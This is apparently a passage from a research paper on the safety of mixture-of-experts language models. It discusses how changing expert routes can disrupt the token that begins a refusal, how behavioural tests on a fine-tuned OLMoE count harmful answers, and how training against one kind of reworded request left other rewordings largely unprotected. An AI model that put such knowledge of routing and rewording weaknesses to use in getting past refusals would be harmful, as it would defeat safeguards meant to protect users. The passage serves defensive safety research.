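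These results are compatible with the route-restoration test, because Caruzzo and colleagues kept the weights fixed and changed the prompt, whereas Liang and colleagues forced old routes on a model trained with new ones. A change in 3 per cent of tokens can also matter for safety if it includes the token that begins a refusal.

Behavioural tests offer more reassurance because they need no gradients. A test that counts harmful answers includes every effect of the router on those answers, however biased its training was. The fully fine-tuned OLMoE gave harmless answers to at least 99 per cent of the test requests on its own routes. However, these tests can miss failures on kinds of requests they don't include. After RASA trained OLMoE on one kind of rewording, the harmless share was 1.00 for that kind but 0.18 and 0.20 for the other two. Further fine-tuning can change the routes again, so developers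 should repeat the tests after each round.

Errors in the reward may be larger than errors in the router's gradient. If a reward model mistakenly favours one kind of harmful answer, even an exact gradient will teach the model to give more answers of that kind. No one appears to have compared the two sources of error in a large mixture-of-experts model, but one batch of answers would be enough for a first estimate. People would re-score the answers, and the developer would compute the reference gradient with both the old and the corrected rewards. The developer could then compare the distance between those two gradients with the router estimator's measured bias on the same batch.
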